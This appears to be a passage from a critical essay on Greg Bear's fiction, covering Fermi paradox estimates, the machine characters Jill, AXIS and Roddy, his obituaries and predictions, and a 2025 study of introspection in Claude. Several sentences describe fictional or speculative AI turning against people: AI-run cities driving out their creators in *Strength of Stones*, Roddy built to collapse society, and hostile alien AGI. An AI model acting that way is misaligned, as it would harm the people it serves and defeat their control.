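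They give a simple example. Suppose that nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at any one star, and that each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the average, 0.1, for all nine, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the probability of its having none is around 4 × 10^−44. If we instead let each factor vary over its whole range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time, though a few very crowded possible galaxies keep the average at 100 civilizations.

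*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* accounts for realistic uncertainties and puts the probability that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy, and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe. The ranges depend largely on how much weight one gives to our failure to find anyone else. These estimates undercut the claim in *Fermi Forge* that we are almost certainly not alone.

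The figures are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, especially those about the origin of life. Ćirković takes life's early appearance on Earth as evidence that simple life is common, and anyone who agrees will think an empty galaxy less likely. Even so, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord don't rule out deadly probes, but they give no reason to believe in them. An empty galaxy explains the silence just as well without assuming that anyone built a weapon.

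### If the aliens are machines

Some writers on the paradox now expect any visitors to be artificial. Astronomy (2016) imagined an "irresponsible digital adolescent" releasing, for no particular reason, machines that spread like a virus. Such a maker would not even need the motive in Bear's novel. Artificial makers would also weaken Kowald's argument, which relies on biological lifespans. An AI that expected to last for millions of years might care about distant stars.

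Sergey Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers what a civilization would do once AI could run its industry in space. He thinks expansion would take little energy. A ten-kilogram probe traveling at one percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy and could cross the galaxy in roughly ten million years. He expects the machines to be quiet because they are small and efficient, not because they are hiding out of fear. He also expects AI to keep their copying under control, since runaway replication would be a major risk to whoever started it. That may be true of most civilizations, but Bear's argument holds if even one is careless or hostile. Ivliev concludes that probably no old civilization of this kind arose close enough to reach us. His discussion of earlier work on probes cites scientists such as Tipler and Carl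 Sagan but does not mention Bear.

In "Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence: The Final Existential Risk?" (2023), the economist Wim Naudé argued that any advanced civilization we encounter will probably be an artificial general intelligence, and that it would threaten our existence. One of his two arguments is that advanced civilizations have strong reasons to colonize the galaxy. The other relies on the dark forest hypothesis. His abstract uses Liu's name for the hypothesis and doesn't mention Bear.

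Among other precautions, Naudé recommends developing AI faster. This is hard to justify on his own premises. If the typical Earth-like planet is almost two billion years older than ours, its inhabitants could be so far ahead that gaining a few decades would make no difference. Hurrying would also leave less time to make our own AI safe.

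## Whether Bear foresaw modern AI: Jill and the 2022 obituaries

The killer machines in *The Forge of God* would be just as deadly whether or not they were conscious, but in *Queen of Angels*, three years later, Bear made consciousness the main question about a machine. He died on 19 November 2022, eleven days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the first obituaries could not compare Jill with it.

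### How Jill and AXIS wake up

Jill knows from the start that she has no self, and this becomes a pressing problem because her work requires her to interpret what is happening to AXIS, the probe's mind. Much of her story consists of conversations with her builder and with herself, which stoutfellow found very moving in the end.

The book's informal test of self-awareness is a variation on the joke about the chicken crossing the road, in which a self-aware individual looks in the mirror to get to the other side. A machine that gets the joke is presumably self-aware. This was a clever idea in 1990, but it's a poor test for a system trained on millions of jokes, which could explain this one whether or not it was self-aware.

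Loneliness brings on the change in AXIS, and Bear came close to explaining why in an exchange with the reader Edmund Horner (2006) in the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives*. He argued that social animals need something like self-awareness to fit into a group, because each has to model its own place there and how the others will react to what it does. If self-awareness serves that purpose, the breakdown of AXIS makes some sense. A mind prepared for a meeting can model both parties, and when the other party never appears, it has only itself left to think about. Bear did not apply the theory to AXIS himself, and the theory leaves a large gap, because a machine could have a detailed model of itself without having any subjective experience.

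According to the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Greg Bear, RIP*, Bear based Jill partly on the self-aware computer in Robert Heinlein's 1966 novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. Heinlein's computer is also lonely, and it is fascinated by jokes. It becomes self-aware because its owners keep adding hardware, and it becomes lonely afterward. In Bear's fiction the loneliness comes first, which may be the most original thing about his machines.

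Other writers have used similar causes for an AI's awakening. *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* (Matthews, 2023) discusses a novella by Catherynne Valente in which an AI becomes aware partly because it longs to reach other AIs it can sense on a network. In a story by Stanisław Lem, a robot assassin discovers her independence by resisting the purpose her makers gave her. Matthews thinks the strongest link between such stories is the discovery of a purpose. By that standard AXIS is an odd case, because it wakes up when its purpose has failed. Matthews's chapter on awakenings covers about a dozen works of fiction but doesn't mention Bear.

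### What Roddy adds

Jill becomes self-aware while people who hope she will are watching, whereas in *Slant*, Seefa Schnee builds Roddy in secret for owners who want society to collapse. Writers on AI risk often distinguish an AI that goes wrong from one that does what a malicious owner wants, and Roddy is mostly an example of the second. Testing him for faults would have helped very little, because the harm came from the job his makers gave him, and nobody who might have objected knew he existed.

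33rd Square's *Greg Bear, Ramez Naam and William Hertling on the Singularity* (2014) summarizes a discussion filmed in Seattle in November 2013, in which Bear heard the other two novelists argue about a related danger. Hertling thought that hobbyists would make their own advances in AI as hardware got cheaper, and that their motives might differ from a company's. IBM's question-answering system Watson had needed $2.5 million of hardware, and he expected hobbyists to have as much computing power at home by the early 2020s. Naam replied that Watson's staff had cost far more than its hardware. He thought it would take tens of thousands of people working for years to make an AI even slightly smarter than a human.

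Roddy is an extreme version of what Hertling described, since one unbalanced genius, Schnee, grows him out of bacteria. Naam has been closer to the truth so far about who builds the strongest systems, which have come from companies with huge staffs and computing budgets. But a small group can download a model someone else trained and adapt it for its own purposes, which takes much less talent than Schnee has.

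### What critics made of the machines

Reviewers did not treat artificial intelligence as the main point of either novel. Kirkus Reviews gave AXIS one sentence in its review of *Queen of Angels* and did not mention Jill. It saw the book as part of Bear's "rather obsessive" interest in whether humanity can be perfected, and thought the impressive parts did not add up to a whole.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the AI plot of *Queen of Angels* in a single phrase, "the coming to consciousness of an AI", as one of several kinds of story in the novel. It also describes a sense of approaching transformation throughout, as if the novel showed one moment in a process that ends with the total victory of information in *Blood Music*. On this reading, Jill is a sign of a much larger change.

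Shalizi mentioned Jill only in passing, as a returning character, and did not name Roddy. He compared *Slant* with *Stand on Zanzibar*, John Brunner's 1968 novel of an overcrowded future, and thought such books were at least as much about the present as about the future. He did check Brunner's predictions against events, writing that the random killers had arrived but recreational sabotage had not reached the predicted level. But he admired *Slant* for its attack on the selfishness of the 1980s and 1990s, which did not depend on Bear being right about the 2050s.

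A search found no AI researcher or writer on existential risk who cites Jill. Vinge's 1993 paper would have been a natural place to do so, since it discussed computers waking up and appeared three years after *Queen of Angels*, but Vinge cited Bear for *Blood Music*.

### What the obituaries credited him with

Most of the tributes are about Bear's books and character, and none of the five described here claims that he predicted anything. Gizmodo reviewed his career and noted the scientific detail in his novels. Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, reported his death and summarized his output and awards. Reactor's *Greg Bear, 1951-2022* (2022) focused on his warmth and on what *Eon* and *Moving Mars* had meant to readers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction (2022) called him one of the great shapers of hard science fiction, and Person (2022), in *Greg Bear, RIP*, thought he was probably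 its best writer in the 1980s.

*Ursa Major* (2022), a friend's memoir in Post Alley, is mostly about Bear's modesty. In 2002 the friend told him that a *New Yorker* reviewer had found "Blood Music" more frightening than Michael Crichton's *Prey*, then a new thriller about swarms of tiny machines. Bear said he would trade any number of his good reviews for one of Crichton's royalty checks.

The strongest claim of foresight came from the website Fantasy Hive and concerned biology. In *Greg Bear (1951-2022)*, Thornton (2022) wrote that *Blood Music* had leapfrogged *Neuromancer* author William Gibson in imagining a world remade by nanotechnology, and that its ideas about engineered life "still feel startlingly relevant". He described *Queen of Angels* as a further exploration of nanotechnology and did not mention its AI.

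The San Diego Union-Tribune, whose obituary appears in Crawford High School Alumni's *In Memory of Gregory Dale Bear*, called Bear's novels "plausible". David Brin told the paper that Bear had a gift for asking good questions and learned by questioning scientists over beer. The paper also noted that *Darwin's Radio*, his 1999 novel about a sudden jump in human evolution, came out less than a year before the first draft of the human genome. That shows good timing more than foresight. The Human Genome Project had been running since 1990, and Bear said he wrote the book because he knew discoveries were on the way.

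The same obituary quotes Bear's best-known remark on the subject, "We're not prophets." He added that science fiction writers let people have their nightmares a little early so that they can prevent them. By that standard, a frightening novel succeeds if it helps prevent what it describes, even though its prediction would then appear to have failed.

GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, did mention artificial intelligence, citing *Strength of Stones*, an early novel in which cities run by AI rise up against their creators. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the cities drive out the beings they existed to serve, and break down themselves. That plot is closer than anything in Jill's story to the usual worry about AI, that a machine built to help people might act against them. But GeekWire cited the novel only as an example of hard science fiction. Its other example was the War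 Dogs trilogy, in which private companies lead the way into space and the colonists on Mars are called Muskies, after Elon Musk. Bear began the trilogy twelve years after Musk founded SpaceX, and described the name as a tribute to Musk's dreams, "if not to what the reality is going to be".

Only one of these tributes links foresight with machine consciousness. Richard Curtis, a publishing colleague, wrote in the January 2023 issue of Locus that Bear had "fearlessly and presciently" taken on nanomedicine, the programming of DNA, computer self-awareness and the existence of souls, among other subjects. The Libertarian Futurist Society reprinted the passage. Nobody can check whether Bear was right about souls, and checking his ideas about computer self-awareness is hardly easier, so Curtis probably meant that Bear wrote about large subjects early. Bear did so with several of the subjects Curtis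 lists.

### Bear as an adviser

*SciFi Master Greg Bear* (Danaylov, 2014) lists NASA, the US Army, the State Department and Homeland Security among the bodies Bear advised, and Lightspeed's *Greg Bear*, an interview from around 2010, adds the CIA and Microsoft. Bear told Lightspeed that he began advising in the 1980s as part of a citizens' council on space policy, which discussed missile defense and the privatization of space. After the September 2001 attacks, worried officials invited novelists and screenwriters to think "odd thoughts" about possible dangers.

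This shows that officials found his imagination useful, but it shows little about AI. Danaylov's list of subjects includes private spaceflight, food safety, microbiology and biological security, but not AI. Lightspeed doesn't mention what he did for Microsoft. Reactor quoted the grandest claim, that the space council "contributed substantially to the end of the Cold War", but it comes from the biography on Bear's own website.

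Bear said that he also took notes on what Homeland Security people told him and used them in *Quantico* (2005) and *Mariposa* (2009). In the same interview he called both thrillers "alarmingly spot on", and said that the handheld germ detectors and networked eyeglasses in *Quantico* were close to reality. Talking to people who were developing security equipment probably helped him describe the next generation of it.

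### Hits and misses

In that interview, Bear was more willing to claim successes than his remark about prophets would suggest. He said that in *Quantico*, which he finished around 2004, he had predicted an economic slump caused by wars and spending without tax increases to pay for them. A severe recession did begin in December 2007, but he was largely wrong about the reason, since its main causes were a housing bubble and reckless lending.

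Bear's best prediction was about electronic books, not AI or existential risk. By his own account, he gave talks in 1992 about a coming revolution in electronic books, holding up a large Hewlett-Packard calculator to show what a reading device might look like in ten or fifteen years. Amazon released the Kindle in 2007, at the end of that range.

Bear's dates for space travel were much too early. In a thread with the reader David Wright (2009) in the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives*, he admitted that in the late 1960s he had thought people might be sending probes to the stars by 2009. Wright teased him that in *Heads*, a short novel set in the world of *Queen of Angels*, fifteen families are already living on the Moon by 2019. Bear's date for AXIS will almost certainly prove too early as well. A probe launched now would have to average more than a quarter of the speed of light for its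 reports to reach Earth by the end of 2047. Voyager 1, the fastest craft leaving the solar system, travels at about 0.006 percent of light speed.

Some of Bear's statements are too vague to count as evidence either way. In the 2013 discussion he agreed that the singularity was inevitable, though he thought self-promotion surrounded the idea. He then said that "in a sense" it was already here, because so many people neither understand their world nor control it. That complaint is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable in 1900, and it leaves out the greater-than-human intelligence that Vinge was talking about.

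The claim that Bear was the first to write about nanotechnology is wrong. Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955) ends with microscopic machines building new factories, and Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) has a planet ruled by swarms of tiny robots. The physicist Richard Feynman proposed building things atom by atom in 1959, and Drexler published a paper on designing proteins as molecular machines in 1981, two years before "Blood Music". Lightspeed more carefully called Bear "one of the first". Glenn's narrower claim, that he was among the first to explore how "wet", or biological, nanotechnology might speed up human evolution, holds up. The Libertarian Futurist Society repeats a similar claim about *Heads*, that it contains the first description of a "quantum logic" computer. That could only be true of fiction, since the physicist David Deutsch had described a universal quantum computer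 in 1985.

### Jill and present systems

In his reply to Horner, Bear said that many of his works explore "problem-solving intelligence without overt self-awareness". This idea is the best argument that he foresaw modern AI, though none of the obituaries mentioned it. Jill is the clearest example, a mind that outthinks everybody before it has a self. Language models now solve very hard problems, and their success hasn't settled whether they are aware of anything. But Bear was thinking mainly about people. He said that most of his own writing happened well below conscious perception, and in the same reply he insisted that human beings are unlike any machine anyone has designed. The idea also wasn't his alone, since it follows from Minsky's theory of mind.

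Jill can also report accurately on her own mind, which present systems can do only in part. In "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a Claude model's internal activity for a particular concept, added that activity while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had added nothing. It could do so before the concept had appeared in anything it wrote, so it wasn't just rereading its own words. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, however, found in 2025 that when language models answered questions about grammar, their answers showed no privileged knowledge of their own internal probabilities. Lindsey did not conclude that Claude is conscious.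 Accurate reports would not prove that it is, since a fuel gauge is accurate without experiencing anything, and inaccurate ones would not rule it out, since people often misjudge why they did something.

Bear put the opposite case in the same novel with Emmanuel Goldsmith, the poet who murders his followers. Horner had asked him about Goldsmith as an example of a person who has lost important human faculties but still seems healthy and ordinary, and Bear agreed that this was one of his themes. A chatbot that talks convincingly about its inner life might be like Jill after she wakes up or like Goldsmith, and its conversation alone would not show which.
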